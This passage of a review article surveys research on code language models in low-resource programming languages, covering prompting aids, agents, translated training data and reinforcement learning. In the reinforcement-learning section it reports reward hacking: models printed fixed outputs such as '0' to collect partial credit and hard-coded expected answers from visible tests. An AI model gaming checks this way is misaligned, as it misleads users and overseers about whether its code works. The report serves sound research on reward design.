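Obvious relationships between languages predicted some of the results. Ruby was a good source language for Crystal, whose syntax imitates it, and Lisp was a good source for its dialect Scheme. But Haskell was a much better source for COBOL than Fortran was, although Fortran and COBOL are similar in age and style. A method that picked sources by their place in the family tree of programming languages did worse than one that also used shared keywords, names and other features. Of these features, shared keywords and names mattered most on average.

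In a follow-up with Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger model, the researchers put three solved examples from one language in the prompt and asked for a program in another. The best predictors of which languages were useful sources of examples were how explicitly the languages write types and how many numbers and strings their programs share. The test used ten languages, which did not include Lua, Julia, R, OCaml or Fortran.

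### Shared features inside the models

If knowledge of methods carries over between programming languages, a model should use some of the same internal parts to process equivalent code in different languages. Two studies looked for these shared parts. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, each containing thousands of small units called neurons that respond more or less strongly to the input.

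Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, examined two Llama models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, as they translated code between seven programming languages. They converted the numbers in the middle layers into the words the model would produce if it stopped there. These were mostly English words and keywords common to many programming languages. For example, when one model was translating a Java loop into Rust and needed to write the two dots that mark a range, words such as `range` and `until` appeared, although neither is a keyword in Java or Rust.

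They also searched for neurons that respond mainly to one language, this time in 11 programming languages and English. Neurons exclusive to one programming language tended to be in the last layers. For C# and Java, which resemble several other languages, they had trouble finding neurons they could switch off without affecting other languages.

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared Python and Rust in two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B. Wilam looked for neurons that respond to a construct, such as a loop, regardless of the surrounding code, then checked how many of them the model also uses for the equivalent construct in the other language. DeepSeek-Coder shared a meaningful number of neurons for all seven pairs of constructs, and Qwen did for six. For loops, the overlap was 53% in DeepSeek-Coder and 34% in Qwen, but for function definitions it was only 15%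 and 4%.

These findings are consistent with a model that works out a solution in a form largely shared across languages and converts it into a particular language near the end. That would explain why a model can solve a problem in Python but fail it in Fortran because it can't write the solution in that language. But neither study included any of the five low-resource languages, and an overlap between neurons doesn't prove that the model uses them to solve problems. Wilam tested this by switching neurons off, but only for Python in Qwen, where four of the seven constructs gave a clear result. Python and Rust also have a lot of public code, and a model may not build the same links for a language it has barely seen.

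### Post-training material

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues say the obvious cause of the gap is a shortage of pretraining code, and a subtler cause is a shortage of post-training material. Post-training needs vetted examples, tests and grading software, which exist mainly for Python and a few other popular languages. The earlier reinforcement learning studies they list used Python, Java or C++. A developer who wants to use reinforcement learning for OCaml usually has to build the problems and test software first.

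This could widen the gap even if models were equally good at every language after pretraining. Practicing on thousands of Python problems makes a model better at solving problems in general, but it also gives the model practice in writing complete, working programs in Python and none in Fortran.

The best sign of such an effect comes from Ivanova and colleagues' contest results, in which OpenReasoning-Nemotron-32B was strong in Python and very weak in Rust, while GPT-OSS-120B did equally well in both. Both developers had access to public Rust code, so the difference probably comes from how they used it or from later training. The models also differ in size and design, so the comparison is only suggestive.

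Post-training can't fully explain the gap, however. Orlanski and colleagues' models had no post-training, and the unbalanced 4B model still scored 14.6% in Python, 4.7% in Julia and 3.0% in R.

However, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues obtained large gains in all five languages using reinforcement learning, without new human-written code in those languages, as a later section describes. Models must therefore leave pretraining with more ability in these languages than their scores show. Measuring how much of the gap post-training causes would require giving one pretrained model the same problems and the same amount of practice in Python and in Fortran, then comparing its scores in both languages before and after. None of the studies above did this.

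## Giving the model examples, documentation or a compiler

Researchers can also study the gap without training a model, by giving an existing one more information in its prompt. Example programs, a grammar summary or a compiler's error messages should help a model that fails in Fortran because it hasn't learned the language, but they shouldn't help much if it can't solve the problem in the first place. The test is imperfect, since a model may fail to use the information it is given. Most of these experiments use languages with even less public code than Julia or Fortran.

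### Examples and documentation for Gleam and MoonBit

Giagnorio and colleagues tried to help the models with Gleam and MoonBit, two languages the models could barely write. In one experiment, software picked the five functions most similar to the task from a collection of real ones (13,534 in Gleam and 2,444 in MoonBit) and added them to the prompt as examples. In another, GPT-4o mini planned the task, turned each step into a question, such as how to sort a list, and summarized the passages of the official documentation that best matched each question. The researchers added these summaries to the prompt.

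Giving the model examples cut syntax errors by 15.36%, and giving it documentation cut them by 8.94%. Examples also gave a higher pass@1 than documentation in 15 of 24 comparisons, so the difference between the two methods is small.

Examples helped mainly on easy problems. With five examples, GPT-4o's pass@1 in Gleam rose from 7.6% to 15.5% on HumanEval and from 20.3% to 30.4% on MBPP, but only from 1.0% to 1.2% on McEval-Hard. The gains were larger for o3-mini in MoonBit, where pass@1 rose from 7% to 39% on HumanEval, from 15% to 46% on MBPP and from 1% to 12% on McEval-Hard.

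Giagnorio and colleagues suggest that MoonBit gained more than Gleam because it has less public code, so extra information helps more, and because its designers wanted it to suit AI tools. The first reason is hard to reconcile with the starting scores, since o3-mini was already better at MoonBit than at Gleam on all three benchmarks. MoonBit may also have gained more because it looks a lot like Rust, while Gleam has no loops, so a model writing Gleam has to change a program's structure as well as its syntax.

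Even with examples, most of the failures in Gleam were syntax errors. Five short functions show only a small part of a grammar, and solving a hard problem is likely to require some of the rest. Further pretraining on the same scarce code worked much better, as the next section describes.

### A two-thousand-token grammar summary

The earlier summary of Cangjie's grammar is 2,146 tokens long, or a few pages, and covers 20 topics such as loops, strings and classes. Cheng and colleagues compared it with two kinds of retrieval, one from the official documentation and one from about 60,000 functions and classes in public Cangjie code. They also tested agents, which are models that work over many turns and can read files, run commands and see the results. Here, the agents could look things up and try the compiler.

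The table shows pass@1 in percent for three of the six models, when they had only a description of the task.

| Help given | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-Coder | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Retrieved code | 23.0 | 16.5 | 33.9 |
| Retrieved documentation | 23.8 | 14.1 | 26.2 |
| Grammar summary | 40.7 | 33.9 | 50.4 |
| Agent | 31.9 | 21.4 | 66.9 |

GPT-5's score rose from 5% to 50% without training or a compiler. It evidently could already solve at least half of these problems but lacked a few pages of information about how to write the answers.

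Retrieval did worse than the summary for all six models, although it searched far more material. The search matched keywords, and a description in English shares few words with the code that would help. For a task about the prefixes of a string, for example, it returned documentation on lists, and the model then called `substring`, which Cangjie doesn't have. Syntax from other languages still caused about 60% of the failures with either kind of retrieval, compared with 30% with the summary. With the summary, though, failures from missing or misused library functions rose from about 175 to 327, because the models now wrote valid Cangjie syntax but called functions from elsewhere.

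Two of the models did better with the summary than as agents, and the agents used many more tokens. Qwen3-Coder used about 1,000 tokens per task with no help, 3,300 with the summary and 34,000 to 36,000 as an agent. In a different agent program it used more than 220,000 and scored slightly lower. It used nearly all of these tokens to reread documentation and earlier turns.

Cheng and colleagues also ran every task with a correct Python solution in the prompt. If the models' main problem were finding the method, this should have helped a great deal. On average, it made almost no difference for the models that were not agents. For GPT-5 with the grammar summary, it lowered pass@1 on the HumanEval tasks from 64.0% to 44.5%. The share of programs that compiled fell by about as much, so the Python code seems to have led GPT-5 to revert to Python syntax. The agents could correct such mistakes after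 seeing the compiler's messages, and three of the four did better with the Python solution than without it.

### Languages designed to be difficult

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) went further and used esoteric languages, which programmers invent as jokes or puzzles. Brainfuck has eight commands and no variables. In Befunge-98, a program is a two-dimensional grid, and execution can move through it in any of four directions. Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda has only functions applied to other functions. The paper counts about 685,000 GitHub repositories tagged as Python, 2,028 tagged as Brainfuck and 11 tagged as Shakespeare.

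The benchmark has 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest increasing subsequence of a list. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 80 in Python and JavaScript. With the full documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 6.2% of the problems in any of the esoteric languages. Giving the models three solved examples raised scores by 0.8 points on average, which could be chance.

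GPT-5.4 had the best score, 11.2% in Befunge-98, when it could revise its program up to five times. After each attempt it received the test inputs, the expected outputs and its program's output. Adding a second model to criticize the code didn't improve on this. No model solved a problem above the easiest of the four levels in any esoteric language.

Full documentation helped very little with Befunge-98, while a few pages helped a great deal with Cangjie. This is probably because Cangjie has loops, functions and classes like those of Java or Swift, so a model mostly needs to learn a new notation for things it already does. Sharma and Chopra point to a similar contrast with an earlier study of Pyth, a very terse relative of Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%.

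These scores may reflect more than missing training data, because the languages are hard by design. To add two numbers in Brainfuck, a program has to read them one character at a time, convert the characters into digits, handle the carries explicitly and convert the result back into characters. Most Python programmers would struggle with this, even with the manual open. Sharma and Chopra write that the exotic syntax matters more than the lack of data.

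They reply that difficulty alone doesn't defeat current models, which have solved olympiad mathematics problems and done well in Rust. But those results only show that the models are good at hard problems in familiar notation, not that a model with plenty of Brainfuck to learn from would find Brainfuck easy. Their repository counts don't fit their explanation neatly either. Befunge-98 had the best scores with 86 repositories, while Whitespace had 125 repositories and no score above zero. They concede that settling the question would take an experiment with invented languages of equal complexity, in which researchers control how much of each language is in the training data.

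The set-up may also have contributed to the zero for Whitespace. Whitespace ignores visible characters, but the researchers' interpreter (the program that runs the code) rejected any file containing them, and the models often added an English introduction or formatting marks. Many of these programs would probably have failed anyway, because the spaces between English words count as instructions.

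### Programs that write programs

A few months later, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026), from the same research group, tested agents on the same problems in four of the languages, leaving out Unlambda because its interpreter was slow. Each agent worked through all 80 problems in one long session. It could save files, reuse them on later problems and run its code without limit. It had three submissions per problem, and after each one it saw only how many of the six hidden tests had passed.

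The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| Agent | Whitespace | Shakespeare | Befunge-98 | Brainfuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, highest reasoning effort | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0 | 87.5 | 80.0 | 80.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8 | 21.3 | 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3 | 7.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3 | 2.5 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

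GPT-5.4 had solved none of the Whitespace problems in the first study and now solved all of them. The agents' scores also varied much more than on ordinary coding tests. The same six agents were within seven points of each other on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from Python projects.

The strongest agents often didn't write Brainfuck or Befunge-98 at all. They wrote Python programs that printed the code. In Brainfuck, the simplest way to print the letter A is to add 1 to a memory cell 65 times and then output it, and one line of Python can produce that program:

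```python
print("+" * 65 + ".")
```

The agents' generators did the same on a much larger scale. They named memory cells and had reusable functions for arithmetic, comparisons and printing numbers. To add two integers, Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck directly, which failed. It then wrote a generator whose 24,500-character output passed every test. The instructions had not suggested writing a generator.

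Sharma and colleagues tested how much the generators mattered by making the two best agents write the code directly. In Brainfuck, Opus 4.6 then solved 27 problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79. The generators did not have to be in Python, since GPT-5.4 solved 77 problems with generators in JavaScript and 79 with generators in Rust.

In Brainfuck, GPT-5.4 solved at most five problems in the first study, 29 as an agent that had to write the code by hand, and 79 when it could use generators. The two studies differ in several ways, so the first increase can't be attributed to running code alone. But the model's ability to solve the problems was the same throughout, and the difference was in how it could get the solution into Brainfuck.

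The researchers then tried to teach weaker agents the trick, giving them either written advice (use a generator, build reusable parts, test locally) or the same advice with a small library of Python helper functions. The library contained no solutions to the problems. The table shows how many of the 80 problems were solved.

| Agent | Brainfuck, no help | With advice | With helper code | Befunge-98, no help | With advice | With helper code |
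|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 12 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 78 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5 | 8 | 53 | 11 | 15 | 64 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Advice barely helped, while the helper code brought Sonnet 4.6 level with Opus 4.6 in Brainfuck and ahead of it in Befunge-98. Haiku 4.5 made no progress with either. When the researchers increased the number of test runs allowed per problem from three to unlimited, Opus 4.6 improved in both languages, Sonnet 4.6 improved only in Befunge-98 and Haiku 4.5 stayed close to zero.

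These scores don't apply directly to OCaml or Fortran. Both languages already have named variables and functions, so an agent has much less reason to write Python that generates the code. But a benchmark that allows one attempt and no compiler probably still understates what a strong model can do in an unfamiliar language. For a weak model, the difference may be slight. The strongest agents may also have seen some code in these languages during training.

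### When a good explanation doesn't lead to working code

To use feedback, a model has to work out what went wrong and then write a correct fix. Wong, Amayuelas and colleagues (2024) studied these steps separately in *Investigating the Transferability of Code Repair for Low-Resource Programming Languages*. Using small models with 7 billion parameters, they compared Perl, Go and Swift, which they class as low-resource, with Python, JavaScript and Java. Perl made up 0.1% and Go 0.32% of one code model's training data.

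CodeLlama, a code language model, wrote programs to solve the HumanEval problems. When a program failed, GPT-3.5 explained the mistake and how to fix it, but wrote no code. CodeLlama then tried again with the explanation in its prompt. GPT-4 judged whether each explanation was accurate and detailed enough to repair the program.

In the low-resource languages, GPT-4 rated 91.1% of the explanations as good, but only 10.0% of the new programs worked. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model often doesn't know the language well enough to carry out a fix, even when the explanation is right.

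The results for Python, JavaScript and Java make this less clear-cut, since 90.0% of the explanations were good but 14.8% of the new programs worked. A good explanation led to working code about 10% of the time in the low-resource languages and 16% of the time in these three, so repair usually failed even in languages the model knew well. The model had also just failed these same problems, and GPT-4's ratings may have been generous. The study supports the idea that weak knowledge of a language makes repair harder, but that is probably not the main reason a 7-billion-parameter model fails at it.

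Fine-tuning the model on complete repairs, with both explanation and code, helped more in the low-resource languages than explanations alone did. A later section covers the effect on syntax errors.

Lang and colleagues tested how well larger models repair OCaml, Haskell and Scala code. They gave the models the output of tools that check code without running it, and repair instructions like those described earlier for OCaml. The models could partly repair both incorrect programs and poor style.

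### What running the code leaves unfixed

A compiler is good at catching shallow mistakes, and its error messages often show what to change, but a program that compiles can still be wrong. In the Cangjie study, 87.2% of the GPT-5 agent's programs for single-function tasks compiled and 84.8% passed the tests, so nearly every program that compiled was right. On the harder tasks, which asked for a whole class with several functions, 67.9% compiled but only 32.1% passed.

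When the prompt included a correct Python solution, the share of classes that compiled hardly changed, at 65.5%, but the share that passed rose to 58.3%. Many of the earlier failures therefore probably came from the agent misreading the task or choosing a wrong method, which the compiler couldn't detect, rather than from difficulty with Cangjie.

Some mistakes about the language, such as those involving Fortran's whole-number division or R's `readline`, also get past the compiler and produce wrong answers without an error message. An agent will notice these only if it runs the program on an input whose answer it knows. Contest problems usually come with sample inputs and outputs, but a scientist who asks for a new simulation may not have any. Julia's loop error is much easier for an agent to fix, because the program stops with an error message containing the variable's name.

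Tests don't measure style either. Lang and colleagues ran style checkers on the programs that had passed their tests. In OCaml, 61% of GPT-4o's correct programs had no violations, compared with 44% of GPT-5's. GPT-5 solved more problems, though, so about 23% of all its programs were both correct and free of violations, almost the same as GPT-4o's 22%. These figures exaggerate the problem, because a redundant pair of parentheses is enough to fail a program. But an agent that stops when the tests pass isn't prompted to fix its style, and the Julia programmers' complaints about translated-looking code were about tools that can run their own code.

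The GPT-5 agent used about 392,000 tokens on each single-function task in Cangjie and 618,000 on each class. Cheng and colleagues compared the agent with asking GPT-5 ten separate times with the grammar summary in the prompt, which took about 46,000 tokens per function. At least one of the ten attempts was correct on 96.3% of the function tasks, while the agent solved 84.8%. On the classes, the ten attempts reached 42.9% and the agent 32.1%.

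The comparison favors the ten attempts, because the agent could submit only one answer. It also depends on having a test suite to pick out the program that works. Without one, the programmer would have to read ten programs in a language that few people know well.

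## Training a model for one language

Including a grammar summary in the prompt or having an agent run tests adds tokens to every request. Training a model, by contrast, costs money once, and programmers can run a small trained model on their own machines. Extra passes through existing public code barely helped StarCoderBase in Lua or OCaml, as described earlier, so researchers have looked for ways to create new training material.

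### Translating tested Python functions

In *Knowledge Transfer from High-Resource to Low-Resource Programming Languages for Code LLMs*, Cassano and colleagues introduced MultiPL-T, which turns Python functions into training examples for Lua, Julia, R, OCaml and Racket. A model that is weak in the target language writes the examples, and tests remove the bad ones. The method has five steps:

1. **Collect Python functions.** The researchers started with 22.3 million functions from The Stack. They kept those that had a written description, returned a value, used only the standard library and passed a type checker. They also removed unfinished functions and any that matched common benchmarks, which left 432,361.
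2. **Write tests in Python.** StarCoder 15B wrote five sets of tests for each function. The researchers ran every test and dropped the ones that failed. They then dropped functions whose tests ran less than 90% of the lines, which left about 133,000.
3. **Translate the functions.** StarCoderBase 15B received the description, the signature in the new language and the original Python code in a comment. It wrote 50 translations of each function, or 100 for OCaml.
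4. **Translate the tests and run them.** This step uses the small translators from MultiPL-E, with no language model involved. The researchers kept only the translations that passed every test.
5. **Remove near-copies and fine-tune.** The final sets range from 37,592 functions in R to 48,194 in Lua. The researchers fine-tuned a separate model for each language.

The software also uses the tests to work out the types that OCaml needs. If the tests call a Python function once with `3` and once with `None`, it gives the OCaml parameter the type `int option`, which means a whole number or nothing, and rewrites `3` as `Some 3`.

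The table shows pass@1 on MultiPL-E's version of HumanEval, in percent, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Lua | Julia | R | OCaml | Racket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoderBase 1B | 12.1 → 17.3 | 11.3 → 15.6 | 5.4 → 8.9 | 1.5 → 9.7 | 4.7 → 11.3 |
| StarCoderBase 15B | 26.6 → 31.0 | 21.1 → 35.2 | 10.2 → 17.3 | 6.9 → 19.9 | 11.8 → 21.0 |
| Code Llama 34B | 38.1 → 43.9 | 31.8 → 43.5 | 18.2 → 25.5 | 18.3 → 27.4 | 15.9 → 29.1 |
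| Code Llama 70B | 41.7 → 44.9 | 41.9 → 44.5 | 23.0 → 28.5 | 23.2 → 29.3 | 21.9 → 33.1 |

Fine-tuning raised every score, with the largest relative gains in OCaml and Racket. StarCoderBase 15B generated all the translations, yet they also improved Code Llama 70B, a larger and better model. After fine-tuning, StarCoderBase 15B did as well in Lua (31.0%) as it had in Python (30.6%), and better in Julia (35.2%).

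The comparison with Python is reasonably fair, because Cassano and colleagues also fine-tuned the 1B model on the original Python functions. Its Python score was 15.1% before and 15.0% after. They suggest that this Python code was already in the model's pretraining data, whereas the translations were new.

The tests were essential. StarCoderBase 15B scored 11.6% after fine-tuning on untested Racket translations, about the same as with no fine-tuning. Removing near-copies mainly saved training time. In Lua, it cut the 1.4 million functions that passed their tests to 48,194. The 1B model scored 17.1% after 12 hours of training on the full set and 17.3% after less than 30 minutes on the smaller one.

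The reported gains are probably a little too high. The researchers scored each model after every pass through the training data and published the best result. In the Python experiment, the 1B model's scores ranged from 10.7% to 15.0% across passes, so choosing the best pass could account for a few points of its gains.

Every MultiPL-T training example is a single standalone function, like every HumanEval problem, so the benchmark can't show how well the fine-tuned models handle other kinds of code. To check for overfitting, the researchers wrote 14 problems that involve custom types, helper functions or outside libraries. On these, the 15B model's OCaml score fell from 50.6% to 42.9% after fine-tuning. The other models held steady or improved, and 14 problems are too few to be sure that the OCaml drop is real.

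Translated code may also keep a Python style. Two experienced Racket teachers graded 70 working programs without knowing which model had written them. The average grade fell from 13.4 out of 15 before fine-tuning to 12.8 after, partly because the fine-tuned model used more nested `if` expressions.

The method also uses a lot of compute, since generating the data took about 10,000 GPU hours, nearly three times as many as all the fine-tuning. It needs a translator for each new language and can only use functions whose inputs and outputs are simple Python values. It did not cover Fortran.

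### Problems that work in any language

Agnostics avoids translation. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues train on whole-program problems, which they score in the same way as their benchmark.

Most of the problems come from Codeforces, a programming-contest website, and already specify their input and output. The researchers kept the ones with a single correct output for each input, so a checker only has to compare text, which gave 5,369 training problems. The researchers excluded problems that overlapped with the benchmark and varied the layout of the prompts so that the model wouldn't depend on one format.

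They also made an easier training set from MBPP by having Qwen 3 32B convert the exercises in the way shown earlier for the non-prime task. Of the 974 exercises, 776 remained. This took less than an hour on two GPUs.

To add a language, a researcher writes a short configuration file. One for Pascal, which the study didn't include, might look like this:

```yaml
prompt: Write the program in Pascal.
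install: apt-get install -y fpc
filename: solution.pas
compile: fpc solution.pas
execute: ./solution
```

The first line goes in front of every training problem. The other lines specify how the harness should install the compiler, name the source file, and compile and run it. Lua needs only four lines because there is nothing to compile. OCaml's file is longer because it also sets up the shell and the Jane Street libraries. The researchers spent about an hour each on OCaml and Fortran, including the time to get the hints from o3.

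The programs run in a sandbox, a sealed environment that limits their use of memory, processor time and files, because one training run tests about 172,000 programs, most of them faulty. Some never stop, and others could print tens of gigabytes within a 30-second time limit, so the harness kills any program whose output overflows a 5 MB buffer. It also reuses its environments, because starting a new one takes about a hundred times as long.

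### The reward and the update

For each problem the model writes 32 programs. A program earns a reward of 1 if it passes every test and 0 otherwise. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2024, then compares the 32 programs with each other and adjusts the model:

```
A_i  = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)
r_it = p_new / p_old
objective = average of min(r_it × A_i,  clip(r_it, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i)
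```

- `R_i` is the reward of program `i`, and `mean(R)` and `std(R)` are the mean and standard deviation of the group's 32 rewards.
- `A_i` is the program's advantage, which is positive if it did better than the group's average and negative if it did worse.
- `p_old` is the probability that the model gave to token `t` of program `i` when it wrote the program. `p_new` is the probability that the updated model gives to the same token, so `r_it` is above 1 if the token has become more likely.
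- `clip` keeps the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is a small number.
- The average covers the tokens of each program, and then the programs.

Training adjusts the model's parameters to increase the objective, which makes a program's tokens more likely if it passed and less likely if it failed. Once a token's probability has moved far enough in the right direction, the clipped term applies, and moving the probability further doesn't increase the objective. This keeps one batch of programs from changing the model too much.

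Suppose two of the 32 programs pass. The mean reward is 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.24, so each passing program has an advantage of 3.9 and each failing program has one of −0.26. The update strongly favors the two successes. If 16 programs pass, the advantages are 1 and −1. If all 32 fail, the model learns nothing from the problem.

Fortran came close to that last case. Before training, 0.09% of Qwen 3 4B's programs for the training problems passed. Each training step used 32 programs for each of four problems, so at first a correct program would turn up about once in nine steps. But a lone success in a group of 32 has an advantage of 5.6, and these rare successes were enough to get training started. o3's hints in the prompt were meant to make them slightly more common.

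### Scores before and after

The next table shows pass@1 on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, in percent, after one training pass through the Codeforces problems. The researchers trained a separate model for each language. The scoring prompts didn't include the hints, so the gains don't come from them.

The "gap closed" columns compare the gain with the distance to the same model's Python score before training, which was 34.34% for the 4B model and 33.51% for the 8B model:

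```
gap closed = (after − before) / (Python − before)
```

| Language | 4B before | 4B after | Gap closed | 8B before | 8B after | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lua | 11 | 23 | 51% | 11 | 25 | 62% |
| Julia | 10 | 22 | 49% | 9 | 25 | 65% |
| R | 10 | 15 | 21% | 9 | 19 | 41% |
| OCaml | 1 | 7 | 18% | 0 | 7 | 21% |
| Fortran | 0 | 15 | 44% | 0 | 17 | 51% |

For Lua and the 4B model, the calculation is (23 − 11) / (34.34 − 11), or 51%. The trained 8B models did about as well as Llama 3.3 70B in Lua and Qwen 3 32B in Julia. In Fortran, both trained models beat Claude Sonnet 4, which scored 12% even with reasoning on.

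The percentages make the method look more effective than it is, because the Lua model was trained on thousands of contest problems in Lua, while the Python score comes from a model without the same training in Python. If that training hypothetically raised the Python score to 40%, the method would have closed 41% of the gap in Lua and 17% in R.

It's hard to guess how much the same training in Python would raise the model's Python score. The gain could be small, because Qwen's developers had probably already trained the model on many Python problems. Training the 4B model in Lua, Julia or R changed its Python score by less than three points in either direction. That suggests the models mainly learned to write the new language, because better problem-solving should have helped in Python too. A Python run with the same problems and settings would measure the gain directly.

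The scores also vary between runs. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues published a score of 23.00% for the Lua model, but two more training runs with the same settings scored 19.87% and 21.58%. Thirteen further runs with other group sizes or temperatures scored between 19.40% and 21.98%, so the published score is the highest of all 16. At 19.87%, the share of the gap closed in Lua would be 38% instead of 51%. A three-point difference is too small to account for the gains in Lua, Julia or Fortran, but it is large compared with the 4B model's five-point gain in R.

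### Other models and easier problems

The Qwen models improved on the single functions in MultiPL-E as well as on contest problems. Training on the easy MBPP problems also raised Qwen 3 4B's score on the contest benchmark from 11% to 15% in Lua and from 10% to 15% in Julia, but its score in R fell from 10% to 9%.

Other model families gained less. The table gives their contest scores in percent, before and after training on the Codeforces problems.

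| Model | Lua | Julia | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 1.0 → 7.5 | 2.9 → 7.8 | 2.1 → 5.9 |
| Phi 4 Mini | 8.0 → 11.8 | 8.1 → 7.7 | 4.7 → 11.5 |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 7.9 → 8.9 | 4.8 → 9.1 | 8.0 → 9.8 |

According to the paper, these models improved in every language, except for Phi 4 Mini in Julia. On MultiPL-E, DeepSeek Coder's score in R rose from 37% to 52%, while the other eight gains were between one and four points.

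Training did not improve Qwen 3 1.7B or Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers suggest that the problems may be too hard for models of this size, which would leave too many groups without a success. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because SmolLM3 also has 3 billion parameters and did improve, despite starting at 1% in Lua.

### Distillation, rejection sampling and partial rewards

Distillation, which fine-tunes a small model on solutions written by a stronger one, might be a cheaper approach. The researchers tested it in Fortran, paying $96 for Sonnet 4 with reasoning to answer 2,000 of the training problems. Qwen 3 4B scored 3% after one or two passes through these answers and 2% after three, compared with 15% after reinforcement learning.

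This is a weak test of distillation. The training set had 1,987 answers, and Sonnet 4 ran out of reasoning budget on the other 13 problems, so the researchers apparently kept every answer it gave, right or wrong. Sonnet 4 solves only 12% of the benchmark problems in Fortran, so many of those answers were probably wrong. Cassano and colleagues had already shown how much training on untested examples hurts a model's performance.

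Another alternative is rejection sampling, which MultiPL-T uses. The model attempts each problem many times, and training uses only the programs that pass the tests. In Fortran, Qwen 3 4B produced 158 correct programs in about 172,000 attempts (0.09%) before reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, it produced about 11,400 in the same number of attempts (6.64%) because it was improving.

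The researchers compare these figures with MultiPL-T's success rate of about 30%, but that rate is the share of functions for which at least one of 50 or 100 translations passed. The comparable figure here is still at most 3%, because only 158 programs were correct. The researchers did not fine-tune a model on those programs. They also did not alternate between sampling and fine-tuning, which would let the model improve between rounds and be a closer competitor to MultiPL-T.

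The researchers tried giving partial credit, which should help when full successes are rare. In two Lua runs, a program earned 0.2 if it ran without an error but printed the wrong answer. The models learned to earn the 0.2 without solving the problem. Many of their programs just printed a fixed string such as `0`, often with a remark that this was a draft. On 105 problems held out of the training data, these models scored 13% and 16%, compared with 25% for the published Lua model. The difference was less clear on Ag-LiveCodeBench-X, where they scored 18.6% and 20.2%. The second score is within the range of the ordinary runs.

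In other experiments, the researchers based the reward only on the tests visible in the prompt, and models wrote the expected answers directly into their code. The all-or-nothing reward gives the model less information but is much harder to cheat.

### Losses in other languages

The paper's results for the two Qwen models contradict its claim that the training does not lower performance in other programming languages. The table shows contest scores in percent.

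| Model | Trained for | Python | Lua | Julia | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 4B | no language | 34.3 | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Lua | 33.0 | 23 | 6.6 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Julia | 35.1 | 8.4 | 22 | 3.9 |
| Qwen 3 4B | R | 31.6 | 9.1 | 7.9 | 15 |
| Qwen 3 8B | no language | 33.5 | 11 | 9 | 9 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Lua | 34.3 | 25 | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Julia | 33.8 | 8.3 | 25 | 7.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | R | 34.5 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 19 |

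After training for Lua, the 4B model fell from 10% to 3% in R and from 10% to 6.55% in Julia. This is negative transfer, a loss of ability in one language caused by training on another. In both Qwen models, training for Lua, Julia or R lowered the score in each of the other two. All 12 comparisons showed a drop, which is very unlikely to be chance even though some of the drops are small. Scores in Python, however, barely moved.

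It also roughly holds for the other three models. DeepSeek Coder and SmolLM3 improved slightly in the languages they weren't trained for, and Phi 4 Mini's scores changed by about a point or less. The Qwen models gained the most from training, so they may also have changed the most. The paper has no such results for OCaml or Fortran.

R scores fell the most, possibly because R's input functions are so unusual that a model's knowledge of them is easily disrupted, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. A lab that works in both Julia and R would need either two models or one trained on both languages and tested to check that it hadn't become worse at either.

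Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel-SFT*, found a similar problem with Llama 3.1 8B. They used GRPO to train it on contest problems in one of 11 languages, then measured its scores in Go, PHP and Ruby. Its scores rose steadily when the training and test languages were the same, but when they differed, the gains were small at best and the scores sometimes fell.

To address this, they fine-tuned the model before the reinforcement learning, using solutions to the same 3,111 problems in eight languages. A larger Llama model translated the solutions from Python, and the researchers kept the translations that passed the tests. They then compared models fine-tuned on the same number of examples. When a model had seen each problem in all eight languages, more of its later gains in C++ or Python carried over to Go, PHP and Ruby than when it had seen different problems in each language or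 only a single language.

The researchers point out that writing code creates little practical need for such transfer, because problems with text input and output already work in any language. They also used transfer to train models to judge whether a program is correct, a task whose training data does depend on the language. None of this directly tests whether the same fine-tuning would have prevented Qwen's losses in R.

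Another option is to change fewer of the model's parameters. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) fine-tuned only the neurons that respond mainly to the target language. This gave better results than LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters, and considerably reduced the losses in other languages.

### Examples first, then reinforcement learning

In *Selective Left-Shift*, Samaraweera, Supun and Perera (2026) built on Agnostics by fine-tuning Qwen 3 8B on correct programs before reinforcement learning. They trained models for Julia and for Ballerina, a language for connecting online services that has almost no public code. They work at WSO2, the company behind Ballerina.

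Stronger models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, first wrote solutions to simple programming tasks. If a solution failed, the model was given the error message or one failed test and tried again. Only solutions that passed all their tests became training examples, fewer than 1,000 for each language. Reinforcement learning then used about 500 contest problems of low to moderate difficulty, about a tenth as many as Agnostics used.

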